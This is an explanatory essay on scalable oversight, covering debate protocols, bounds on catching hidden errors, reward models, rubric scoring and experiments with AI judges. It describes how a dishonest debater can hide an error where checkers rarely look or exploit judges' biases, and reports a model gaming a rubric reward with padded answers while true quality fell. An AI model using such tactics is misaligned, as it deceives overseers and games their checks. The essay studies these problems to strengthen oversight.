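Suppose the conclusion about the trials rests on three levels of majorities. Most trials favour the drug, each trial's result rests on most of its outcome measures, and each measure rests on most of the hospitals that reported it. If no step has a sensitivity above 4, one debate catches a false conclusion with probability at least 1/4³, or 1/64. If the report is instead a conjunction of twenty sub-claims at each of three levels, that minimum falls to 1/20³, or 1/8,000. At these minimum probabilities, the opponent would need about 190 debates in the first case and about 24,000 in the second to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the debater at least once.

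The tree of conjunctions has only 8,000 claims at the bottom, so random search is no better than reading them all. But a three-level tree with 99 branches at every step has about 970,000, and random search then requires much less reading.

The opponent needs only to understand how the argument fits together and never has to work out which sub-claim is false, so an obfuscated argument gives the debater no special advantage. The guarantee also holds for every question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's.

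The opponent may not always be necessary, since it does little more than calculate weights and pick at random. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a single AI system can prove its answer to a judge, who checks only a few of the human judgements behind it, if changing a small fraction of those judgements would never alter the answer. This method requires the whole calculation to be fixed in advance, while a debater can build the tree as the debate proceeds. Its condition is also somewhat cruder than sensitivity, because it treats all the judgements alike. For example, if 17 of the 66 listings are wrong, checking one of the 99 trials at random finds an error about one time in six, while checking one of the 66 finds one about one time in four.

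### Why better rules would not help

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions can do much better. They consider a checker that combines the judge with an honest opponent, sees the whole tree and may ask the human judge m questions about the claims at the bottom. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, there is some way to make the top answer false that changes the checker's chance of accepting it by at most m/ρᵈ. The checker must therefore ask at least 0.9 × ρᵈ questions to be right 95 per cent of the time, whether the answer is true or false. With three levels (d = 3), that is 58 questions when ρ is 4 and 7,200 when ρ is 20.

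For example, if a checker looks up five of twenty facts in a single level, at least one fact has no more than a one in four chance of being looked up. A dishonest debater can put the error in that fact. For other aggregators, the weights w show where to put the errors. Over several levels, the sensitivities multiply. Li and colleagues relate this to a general theory of composed functions by Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013).

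The bound assumes that each claim at the bottom raises a different question. If all twenty facts depended only on whether the AI system had opened the right file, one look at the file would settle them all.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures a different quantity, the number of bits of a debate a judge must read to decide correctly, and concludes that complex tasks may need very little human judgement. This is compatible with the bound, because a judge may need to read only one line of each debate but still need thousands of debates before one reaches the error.

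### From sensitivity to commitment

These theorems are about finding errors and do not mention commitment, but they support an inference about it. Call a sub-claim decisive if reversing its answer alone would reverse the answer for the whole. A judge who endorses the whole because of the debater's list has to defend every decisive sub-claim, since giving up any one of them while keeping the rest of the list means giving up the conclusion. All twenty facts are decisive, but no single trial is when 66 are listed as favourable.

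The sensitivity is at least the number of decisive sub-claims, because each one is a sensitive block by itself. It is at most the total number of sub-claims, because giving each a weight of 1 always satisfies the dual program. It reaches that maximum only if every sub-claim is decisive. A block of two or more sub-claims adds its weight to the total once, but that weight counts toward the limit for each sub-claim in the block, so the total can reach the maximum only if all the weight is on single sub-claims.

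For a given number of parts, a hidden error is therefore hardest to catch exactly when endorsing the whole answer commits the judge to every part. When the answer needs only a comfortable majority of its parts to be right, oversight takes little effort and endorsing the answer doesn't commit the judge to any particular part.

The aggregator alone doesn't settle which sub-claims a judge must defend. "Most of the trials favour the drug" implies nothing about trial 41. But suppose the judge's only ground for it is a list of 99 trials, 50 favourable (including trial 41) and 49 unfavourable. If the judge gives up the claim that trial 41 is favourable and still accepts that the 49 are unfavourable, the judge must also give up the conclusion. The judge is therefore as committed to each of the 50 favourable results as if the answer were a conjunction of them.

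Endorsing an answer with high sensitivity doesn't always commit the judge to each sub-claim. Suppose each of the twenty facts has two sources, either of which is enough to establish it, and the AI system says that both support it. The sensitivity is still 20, because an error in both sources for any one fact would overturn the report. But the judge can reject any one source and still accept everything else.

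A judge who doesn't need every fact can make errors easier to catch by endorsing a weaker claim. If the judge endorses only "at least 18 of the 20 facts are right", and the debater says all 20 are, it takes three errors to overturn the claim. The sensitivity falls to 20/3, about 6.7, and the chance of catching a false claim over three such levels rises from 1/8,000 to about 1/300. But this verdict is of little use to a doctor who needs the dose, because it can be correct even if the dose is wrong.

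Sensitivity matters only for errors that nobody can locate. If the report gives the wrong year of approval and the opponent knows the right one, the opponent can point out the error, however sensitive the conjunction is. Sensitivity also doesn't matter when the debater has to write out the entire argument and the opponent can read all of it.

### Judges who make mistakes

Both protocols treat human judgement as an oracle, a source whose answers are correct by definition. Real judges make mistakes, and these matter most when the chance of catching a dishonest debater is small. Suppose a judge gets one bottom-level claim in a hundred wrong, at random. An honest debater then loses 1 per cent of debates. A dishonest debater whom the opponent catches with probability 1/64 loses about 2.5 per cent, which is noticeably more. If that probability is 1/8,000, the dishonest debater loses 1.01 per cent,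 and the difference is too small to distinguish from the effect of the judge's own mistakes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* shows that a similar problem can arise in training, where a few wrong verdicts can lead to a large error in what the model learns.

Repeating the debate doesn't help if judges make the same mistake every time. A commenter on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving asked what would happen if people always rated claims with a negative tone as improbable. The prover writes the sub-claims, so it could choose wording that exploits this bias. Irving agreed that such biases are a big issue. Debate only speeds up a huge calculation built from human judgements, and a biased judge can make the full calculation unsafe before any debate begins. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe)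 based on debate, and lists "good human input" among its assumptions. It limits the sketch to research questions where it expects people to have less systematic bias.

### True arguments that the protocols turn away

If exactly 50 of the 99 trials favour the drug, the conclusion is true, but an honest debater who says so loses at once when the limit is 4. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural, because people should distrust any argument that relies on fuzzy judgements and would fail if one of them were wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the restriction to how scientists test a review of many studies by leaving out one study at a time. Leaving out a favourable trial turns 50 of 99 into 49 of 98, which is no longer a majority.

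This defence suits reviews of evidence better than mathematics, where one false step invalidates a proof. Beth Barnes objected that the stability condition in the 2025 version of prover-estimator debate excluded any argument in which errors can add up, such as a conjunction or a proof that needs all its steps. The corrected condition allows such arguments but requires a ρ as large as the number of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and debate only the claims that rest on softer evidence.

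Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that, under the 2025 definition, enough independent evidence for the claims at the bottom of an argument always makes a stable version of it possible, through repeated majority votes. They leave open whether a judge could tell that the evidence is independent. Under the corrected definition, extra sources for each fact can't bring the sensitivity of a twenty-fact conjunction below 20, since whatever overturns one fact still overturns the conjunction. An honest debater whose twenty facts are all true must therefore ask for a higher sensitivity limit, which means many more debates, or defend a weaker claim than the one they know to be true.

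## What a reward or rubric score says about the parts of an answer

A judge who gives the drug report 7 out of 10 hasn't called it true. The judge may have found an error and taken off three points, or found no errors and disliked the writing. Much of AI training uses grades like this, or preferences between answers, rather than verdicts of "correct".

Whether a grade is an endorsement depends on what the people who use it have agreed it means. If a hospital's reviewers give 8 or more only to reports they would sign, an 8 commits the reviewer to everything a signature would. Without such a rule, a judge who gives a 7 is committed at most to the claim that the report deserves a 7, which doesn't commit the judge to the half-life the report gives for the drug.

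### How helpers affect the grade in recursive reward modelling

In recursive reward modelling, earlier systems help a person grade the next one. Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce it, so a helper can have a simpler task than the system it helps to grade. If the new system writes fantasy novels, for example, the helper might summarise the plot, check the spelling and describe how the characters develop. If the new system does scientific research, the helper might check whether the experiments were sound and whether the paper reports them accurately. Leike's (2019) talk slides illustrate the research case with a short list of such checks, which lead to a thumbs-up from the person.

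The reward model learns only from the final grade. Suppose the helper wrongly reports that the experiments were sound. The person grades the paper too highly, the reward model learns to predict high grades for similar papers, and the new system learns to write them. If that system later helps to grade a more capable one, the mistake can spread further. The person would cite the helper's report if they had to defend the grade, so they are committed to it as a premise, but the grade does not record that premise.

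Leike and colleagues suggest that one helper could propose how to divide up the evaluation while another looks for aspects the first left out. They think that if the errors at each level stay within bounds, one could argue that the whole series of systems is aligned, much as in a proof by mathematical induction.

The bound matters because the number of helper answers grows quickly. Suppose that grading the drug report raises four sub-questions, that each answer depends on four narrower answers, and that each of those depends on four more. The grade depends on 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 answers. If each is right 95 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all 84 are right is 0.95^84, or about 1.3 per cent.

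Leike and colleagues mention groups of agents as one possible way to reduce mistakes. If several helpers answer each question and the majority decides, the figures improve considerably.

| Helpers per question | Chance that the majority is right on one question | Chance that it is right on all 84 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 54% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 91% |

This works only if helpers make independent errors on the same question. Leike and colleagues say the helpers may be copies of one system, and five copies that misread a table in the same way are no better than one.

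Redundancy can also come from how the answers combine. Suppose there is one helper per question, and each helper is right 95 per cent of the time if at least three of the four answers it relies on are right, and always wrong otherwise. The judge then receives at least three right answers to the four main sub-questions about 97 per cent of the time, although the chance that all 84 answers are right is still only 1.3 per cent. A judge can therefore have good grounds for a grade while being almost certain that some helper made a mistake. If a grade can be right despite such mistakes, giving it doesn't commit the judge to any particular helper's answer.

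### Why preferring an answer doesn't endorse it

Many reward models learn from comparisons instead of grades. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a person who can't tell whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still know which of two answers is more accurate. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that

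chance that a judge prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the chance that A is preferred to B is about 73 per cent. The same holds for scores of 102 and 101, or −5 and −6, because only the difference counts.

If a developer decides that a score above zero means "true", adding a large enough constant to every score makes every answer count as true without changing any prediction about which answers judges prefer. The comparisons fit both sets of scores equally well, so they can't show that any score means "true". Judges normally compare answers to the same question, so the developer could also add a different constant for each question without changing these predictions. The scores therefore don't show whether a report on one drug is better than a report on another.

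Sometimes no set of scores fits the comparisons. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 73 per cent of the time. A would have to score one point more than B, B one point more than C, and C one point more than A, which is impossible. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that exact scores exist only if the differences around every such circle add up to zero, and notes that practitioners fit the model whether or not this condition holds.

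A judge who prefers A to B is committed to A being better in whatever respect the instructions specify. The judge can still believe, without contradiction, that both are false. For example, A might give twice the safe dose and B ten times the safe dose. The preference also doesn't reveal what the judge thought of the individual parts. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one can work out a preference from item-by-item grades of two answers, but not the reverse.

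This is a problem when developers generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one, since all of them may be bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, tested this on a task about the sentiment of film reviews. The number of unacceptable answers that got through more than doubled as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. To fix this, they let judges reject every answer. Rejection gets a score of zero, so a positive score means that a typical judge would accept the answer more often than reject it. A version that gave no answer unless one scored high enough reduced these failures by 70 per cent.

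A positive score of this kind comes much closer to an endorsement, because it reflects a decision to accept an answer, not just rank it. But the standard for acceptance varies. Rho and Lee expect people to tolerate fewer faults in answers to factual questions than in creative writing. A judge who accepts a report despite a wrong approval year hasn't endorsed that year.

### How rubrics combine their items

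A rubric breaks the grade into separate criteria. A grader, usually a language model, decides whether the answer meets each one, and an aggregator combines the results into a score. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes adding or averaging the results as the default. If the criteria are weighted, the score is the combined weight of those the answer meets, divided by the combined weight of all of them.

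Suppose a rubric for the drug report has ten items, including the right dose, half-life and year of approval. Report A meets nine of them but gives ten times the safe dose. Report B says only true things and meets seven items, including the dose, but leaves out the other three.

| Aggregator | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Sum in which the dose counts five times as much as any other item | 0.64 | 0.79 |
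| All or nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Equal weights, but a dangerous dose cancels the score | 0 | 0.70 |

With equal weights, the dangerous report, A, beats B. B lacks three items that A has, so A loses if the dose counts more than three times as much as any other item. But even if the dose has a weight of 5, a shorter report that gives the right dose and meets only three other items scores 0.57, less than A's 0.64. Whatever fixed weight the dose has, an answer can make up for getting it wrong if the rubric has enough other items.

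A veto item prevents credit for other parts of an answer from offsetting a serious failure. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers questions about images, a confirmed violation of a "pitfall" criterion cancels the credit for both the final answer and the other criteria.

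With equal weights, a total of 0.9 implies that the answer met nine of the ten items, but not which nine, so someone who sees only the total and accepts it isn't committed to the answer's claim about the dose. A total of 1 does imply that the answer met every item, and with the veto, any score above zero implies that the dose wasn't dangerous. A grader who ticks "gives the right half-life" has endorsed the answer's claim about the half-life, whatever the aggregator does afterwards, though the total usually doesn't show which claims the grader endorsed.

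A tick covers only its criterion. If no item concerns drug interactions, a report could score 1 and still contain a false statement about warfarin. A tick also doesn't guarantee that the grader checked everything in the criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined 53,447 ticks that a training grader had given but three stronger models unanimously rejected. In 32.9 per cent of them, the criterion required both A and B but the answer contained only one, so endorsing the conjunction committed the grader to a part that was missing.

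### What training on the total teaches about a false part

Group relative policy optimisation, a common training method, generates several answers to the same question and rewards each by how far its score is above or below the group's average. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this method and gives every token (a small piece of text) in an answer the same reward.

If the group consists of reports A and B with equal weights, the average score is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so A gets +1 and B gets −1. Training then makes everything in A more likely, including the dangerous dose, and everything in B less likely, including the right dose. If the group also contains report C, which is the same as A except that its dose is right, C scores 1.0. A then gets about +0.27, B −1.34 and C +1.07. The right dose appears in B and C, whose values add up to −0.27, so training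 on this group still slightly favours the wrong dose.

Over many groups, training should favor the right dose if it appears equally often in thorough and sketchy reports, because it always adds a tenth of a point. But some items are much easier to learn than others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that a weighted sum adds a fixed amount for each item met, however hard it is to meet. If an urgent medical decision and a reminder to drink water have the same weight, a model can raise its score more easily by learning to add the reminder.

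The paper tested this by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions with a weighted sum as the reward. The model's score on detailed rubrics for each case rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on doctor-written criteria that weren't used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in text. The incentive was already present before training. In edits to the untrained model's answers, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

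Grouping the same items and giving credit for a group only if the answer met every item in it raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. In a group of three, if the model meets each of the other two items half the time, independently, meeting the third earns the group's credit only one time in four. A version that also rewrote each group and added a condition that would void its credit, such as delaying urgent care, reached 36.8. Making the answers shorter or changing the weights had almost no effect. These results are good evidence that the aggregator caused much of the damage in medicine, but no version got back to the untrained model's 54.1. The groups' scores are still added together, so a model can make up for failing one group by satisfying another. Partial credit within groups did about as well as the strict rule, which suggests that the important change was to stop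 giving credit for each item separately.

The all-or-nothing rule also has a drawback, because it gives both A and B a zero, and a model trained on these scores can't learn from the difference between them. When all the items were in a single group, every answer got the same score in about two thirds of the paper's sets of answers.

In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a scoring rule between a sum and a veto for items that deserve credit only if another item holds. Citing evidence for a dose, for instance, deserves little credit if the dose is wrong. Suppose a grader is 90 per cent sure that a report cites evidence for its dose, but only 10 per cent sure that the dose is right. A plain sum counts the citation as 0.9. If the right dose is a strong prerequisite, their method keeps all of that credit when the dose is right and a fifth of it when the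 dose is wrong, so the citation counts as 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), about 0.25. Training with this rule gave a model an average score of 72.6 on three benchmarks, compared with 66.4 for a plain sum and 64.0 for a rule that removed the credit completely. Lv and colleagues explain that a strict rule is brittle because one grading mistake about a prerequisite can wipe out credit that an answer deserves.

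These methods still produce one number for the whole answer. Step-by-step grading instead gives each part its own reward. In report A, the sentence about the dose would get a low reward and the nine correct statements would get high ones, so training could discourage the false sentence without discouraging the rest. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes SRaR, a 2026 method that assigns rubric items to individual steps of mathematical reasoning for this purpose.

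Each step's grade is closer to an endorsement of that step, but how close depends on what the grader had to decide. Suppose step 3 gives the wrong weight for the patient and step 4 correctly multiplies that weight by the dose per kilogram. A grader who checks whether each step follows from the one before will pass step 4. That commits the grader only to the claim that the dose is right if the weight is right.

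One reason to grade only the outcome, given by Leike and colleagues, is that it can be very hard to work out which actions led to a good result (credit assignment). In the board game Go, people can often see who won without knowing which moves were responsible. Reward modelling leaves that problem to the system in training, which may discover methods that a person would never have suggested. A judge who had to approve every step might reject a brilliant one. But a judge who grades only the result hasn't endorsed any of the steps, and training on that grade can reinforce bad steps that happened to come before a good result.

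### Better criteria and better questions

Rubrics can also fail because their criteria are poor. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested language models as judges on 350 difficult pairs of answers from the JudgeBench benchmark. Without a rubric, GPT-4o chose the better answer 55.6 per cent of the time. With rubrics that a model had written from the question alone, its accuracy fell to 42.9 per cent. Shen and colleagues think that generic criteria added noise or distracted the judge.

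Their own method, recursive rubric decomposition, works as follows:

1. A model reads the question and eight sample answers, and proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones, because a criterion that many answers meet does little to separate them.
3. The method discards criteria that overlap with others, or that favour answers from a weaker model over those from a stronger one.
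4. It stops after rejecting a set number of proposals, then reduces the weight of criteria that tend to agree with each other.

The average number of criteria grew from 7.4 to about 20, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 73.3 per cent. Part of this gain came from showing the model sample answers, which alone raised accuracy to 66.8 per cent. The filter in step 3 is a rough substitute for human judgement, since a stronger model's answer isn't always better.

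The theory behind the method assumes only that each criterion favours the better answer more often than not, and that the criteria's errors aren't too closely related. For example, if 21 independent criteria each favour the better answer 60 per cent of the time, a majority of them will favour it about 83 per cent of the time. If all 21 always agree, the figure stays at 60 per cent, which is why the method reduces the weight of related criteria. A judge can therefore rely on the total while expecting many of the individual criteria to favour the worse answer. As with the 99 trials, accepting the overall result doesn't commit the judge to each part of the evidence for it.

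*DecomposeRL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) trains a model to break up claims instead of criteria. To decide whether a document supports or refutes a claim, the model splits the claim into questions, answers each from the document, and then gives a verdict. To find out whether a question was useful, a second model works out the verdict from all the answers, and then again without that question's answer.

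| Verdict from all the answers | Verdict without this answer | Score for the question |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1 (necessary) |
| Right | Right | ½ (redundant) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 (neutral) |
| Wrong | Right | −1 (harmful) |

Roy Dipta and colleagues tried asking the second model how relevant each question was, but it gave nearly every question a score of about 0.9. They use the lowest of the questions' scores rather than the average, so that other questions can't make up for a harmful one. If three questions score 0, 0 and −1, the average is −0.33 but the lowest is −1. When the verdict is right, the model gets the full score only if every question was necessary.

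The test is like asking whether a sub-claim is decisive, except that it removes an answer instead of reversing it. If either of two sources is enough to establish a fact, removing just one leaves the verdict unchanged, so both count as redundant.

For a similar reason, the method multiplies three other scores for each question: whether the document can answer it, whether it asks about only one thing, and whether the model's answer is faithful to the document. An answer that contradicts the document gets zero, however good the question is. But the method adds the results to several other rewards, including one for the right verdict, so high scores on those can still partly offset a low result.

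The trained seven-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 86.3 per cent on nine sets of test claims from the same sources as its training data, and 69.8 per cent on two sets from other sources. These figures give supported and refuted claims equal weight. Without this training, the same model reached at most 83.7 and 68.5 per cent. Leaving out the necessity score hardly changed the first result but lowered the second to 65.0 per cent, so the score seems to help mainly with unfamiliar material. The researchers supplied the documents, so a "supported" verdict means only that the document supports the claim, and the document could be wrong. The best way to split a claim may also depend on the checker. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites earlier work in which the best size for sub-claims varied with the model that verified them.

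### When every part passes but the whole misleads

Suppose a patient's blood pressure fell on Monday, and the patient first took a drug to lower it on Tuesday. If a report says "The patient took the drug. The patient's blood pressure fell," both sentences are true, but most readers will wrongly conclude that the drug worked. A grader who checks each sentence against the records will pass both.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) builds a test set from texts that contain only true statements but put them in an order that suggests a false story. It proposes a score that checks the order of events as well as each fact. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of discussions between AI models, observes that the facts remaining after a discussion can also mislead if the caveats or the evidence against them have dropped out. *RCMN* (2026) defines misleadingness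 as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence supports, whether or not the message's individual statements are true.

This is the best argument for grading an answer as a whole. The conjunction of the two sentences about the patient is true, so the argument doesn't refute agglomeration for truth. The false claim that the drug lowered the patient's blood pressure isn't one of the conjuncts, so a judge who endorses every sentence isn't committed to it. But if "correct" also means "not misleading", endorsing every sentence doesn't commit the judge to calling the report correct.

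Jiao and colleagues argue that a grader that considers everything at once spreads its attention too thinly and misses small but important errors. Their grader first picks the few criteria that matter most for the given answers, then rereads the answers with those criteria in mind. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that giving one score for the whole checklist worked about as well as the paper's grouped rubric in medicine, but much worse in science, where the criteria required detailed derivations.

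A rubric can include items such as "presents events in the right order" or "mentions the main evidence against its conclusion". But the grader has to read the whole report to apply either item, and also has to know what the report left out to apply the second.

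## Experiments on judging answers whole and in parts

There is more evidence about agglomeration than about distribution, because researchers have mostly tested whether judges reach the right verdict on an answer and have less often asked them afterwards about the parts they didn't examine. An experimenter can test agglomeration by collecting verdicts on the parts, combining them and comparing the result with the truth about the whole. Testing distribution requires asking a judge who accepted the whole a further question about a part.

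### People who each saw one step

Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide reasoning into small tasks, ran an experiment in 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert argued for the claim with a few sub-claims, each supported by short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations on the other side. Some judges assessed how likely a sub-claim was, given the quotations. Others assessed how likely the main claim was, assuming that all the sub-claims were true. At least four people judged each step, and Ought counted the main claim as true only if every step passed.

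The 49 arguments had about four steps each. People who saw only the main claims could not tell the true ones from the false ones. Step-by-step judging accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69 per cent. However, Ought chose the unusual pass mark behind this result after seeing the data. A claim failed if practically anyone rated any of its steps below 23 per cent. When Ought used the median rating and a pass mark of 75 per cent, accuracy fell to 55 per cent, hardly better than calling every claim false.

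Participants caught some steps that had almost no support. Nine of the arguments for false claims contained a step with a very low rating, compared with one of the arguments for true claims. Participants were worse at noticing missing evidence. Ought examined nine false claims that had passed under a moderate pass mark and found that in eight of them, participants had failed to notice that something important was missing.

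For example, one claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the sub-claims, the reviewer emphasised the film's politics, described its politically charged reception and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. These all sound relevant, but they don't show that the politics pleased the reviewer, who in fact admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could reply only with quotations, and so couldn't explain that the sub-claims didn't support the claim.

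In this failure of agglomeration, people accepted the parts and then a whole that didn't follow from them. The method also failed in the other direction, because some true claims had no single piece of strong evidence. In one review, a paragraph about the everyday indignities of a character called Ruth showed that the reviewer liked the film, although no single sentence was strong evidence of this.

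When every step must pass, such losses become more likely as arguments get longer. If judges pass each sound step 80 per cent of the time, independently of the other steps, an argument with four sound steps passes only 41 per cent of the time. The experiment could not test distribution, because no participant gave a verdict on a whole argument. Ought calculated that verdict from the verdicts on the steps, so a claim could pass only if all its steps had.

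### Debates about stories the judge had not read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested judges who gave a verdict on a whole answer without seeing most of the evidence. Two debaters who had read a science fiction story defended different answers to a question about it, one of them correct. The judge had not read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. In a comparison condition called consultancy, the judge talked to a single expert, who defended the wrong answer half the time. Most of the 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, came from New York University's debate team.

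Judges chose the correct answer in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. On average, a debate revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story. When GPT-4 replaced the experts, judges were correct in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies, so debate had no advantage. Michael and colleagues attribute this partly to GPT-4's poor use of evidence and its inability to argue convincingly for wrong answers.

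Consultants quoted slightly more of the story in each round than debaters did. The researchers suggest that debaters need fewer quotations because a claim becomes more credible when the opponent cannot refute it. If so, judges were drawing the inference from silence that debate relies on, but the experiment did not measure this directly. Silence was not always a good guide. In 46 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 25 per cent, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

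Judges were also too confident. When they were at least 95 per cent sure of their verdict in a human debate, they were right only 88 per cent of the time.

Obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in these debates, although Barnes and Christiano had found them hard to deal with in debates about physics. Michael and colleagues point out that the physics debates had a recursive structure, no quotations from a source and no conversation with the judge, and used tricky questions to look for the limits of debate. Errors were probably also harder to hide in debates about the stories. Both debaters had read the whole text, which averaged about 6,300 tokens, so an honest debater could look up any disputed event, while a long physics argument may have no text to check. The researchers also acknowledge that there may be a dishonest strategy strong enough to defeat debate that their debaters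 didn't find.

The verdicts are little help in determining whether endorsement of an answer extends to each of its sub-claims. Judges had to pick an answer, and the instructions did not require them to vote against anyone caught in a lie. At least one debater defending the correct answer lied. A judge could therefore rightly endorse an answer while rejecting something its defender said. Nobody asked the judges which of the winner's unchallenged statements they believed.

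### Adding a critic or a second adviser

More recent experiments use AI models as judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model writes a program or solves a visual puzzle and then argues for its answer. In the debate condition, a critic also reads the answer and explains why it agrees or disagrees. A weaker model sees the problem, the answer and the arguments, and judges whether the answer is correct.

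The researchers scored judges by how well they identified both correct and incorrect answers. They also reviewed a selection of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had done some checking of its own.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge's own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points | 99% and 98% |
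| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% and 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% and 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% and 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% and 53% |

A simpler prompt for the judge reduced the gain in the first row to 7.3 points. In the three pairings with clear gains, judges approved wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often. In these pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairings, the critic had no such advantage, and judges tended to summarise its opinion instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to separate the effects of the critic's advantage and the judge's checking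 from each other or from the effect of general ability.

As with the dosing program, a critic can refute a program by naming one input on which it fails. The judge then applies distribution in reverse, reasoning that a correct program would work on this input and the program doesn't, so it is incorrect. This helps explain why a critic is useful even to a judge who can see the whole program. But the researchers recorded only the verdict on the program. They did not ask judges who had approved a program whether they would stand by its output on an input nobody had mentioned.

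Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairings, judges who also saw later rebuttals gave the same verdict as with the first statement alone 94 to 99 per cent of the time. The rebuttals in this experiment did not split the answer into ever smaller claims, so this result doesn't show that long recursive debates are pointless. A little checking is not always better than none, because a judge who confirms a true but irrelevant statement may then trust the wrong side.

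Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, paired two strong models that had given different answers to a difficult multiple-choice question. The models looked for the crux, the premise or step that explained their disagreement, and after each exchange either could adopt the other's answer. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, then read the discussion and chose an answer. On each of the 620 questions, exactly one of the two models had started with the correct answer.

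| How the judge got help | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Ordinary debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who did not interact | 57.0% |
| Advisers who tried to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |

Ordinary debate did about as well as choosing between the two advisers' answers at random. Resolving the disagreement worked better on average, but not on the hardest questions with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers. On those questions, judges did best with advisers who never interacted, at 57 to 58 per cent compared with 38 to 39 per cent. With stronger judges and the same advisers, debate did slightly better than collaboration.

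The judge, GPT-4o-mini, contributed very little. It adopted the advisers' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, including some where that answer was wrong. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an "agreement trap". Always accepting the first answer of the better adviser in each pair would have given 64.6 per cent accuracy, but a judge would have to know in advance which adviser was better.

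Settling a crux is only a limited test of agglomeration. The final answer depends on the disputed premise and on every premise that neither adviser questioned, and a mistake that both advisers share never becomes a crux. Because the experiment measured only whether the final answer was right, it can't show whether the judge had grounds for the undisputed premises or would have accepted them if asked.

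### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

A common way to make an AI judge more careful is to have it break an answer into claims and check each one. But the instructions for this are often longer than those for judging the answer whole, so an improvement might come from the extra instructions. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared the two methods using the same inputs and similarly detailed instructions. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labelled the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported.

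The most informative results came from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous questions that need several answers. Half of the candidate answers were exact copies of the reference, and the rest contained only the first half of the correct answers. A third method split the reference, rather than the candidate, into claims and checked whether the candidate covered each one.

| Judge | Splits the candidate | Judges the candidate whole | Splits the reference |
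|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% |

Splitting the candidate answer into claims made judges less accurate, because half of a correct answer may contain only true claims and still be incomplete. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16 per cent of the half answers as incomplete when it split the candidate, compared with 87 per cent when it split the reference answer. Agglomeration has the same gap for the drug report's statement about retractions, because a list of checked trials may leave some out.

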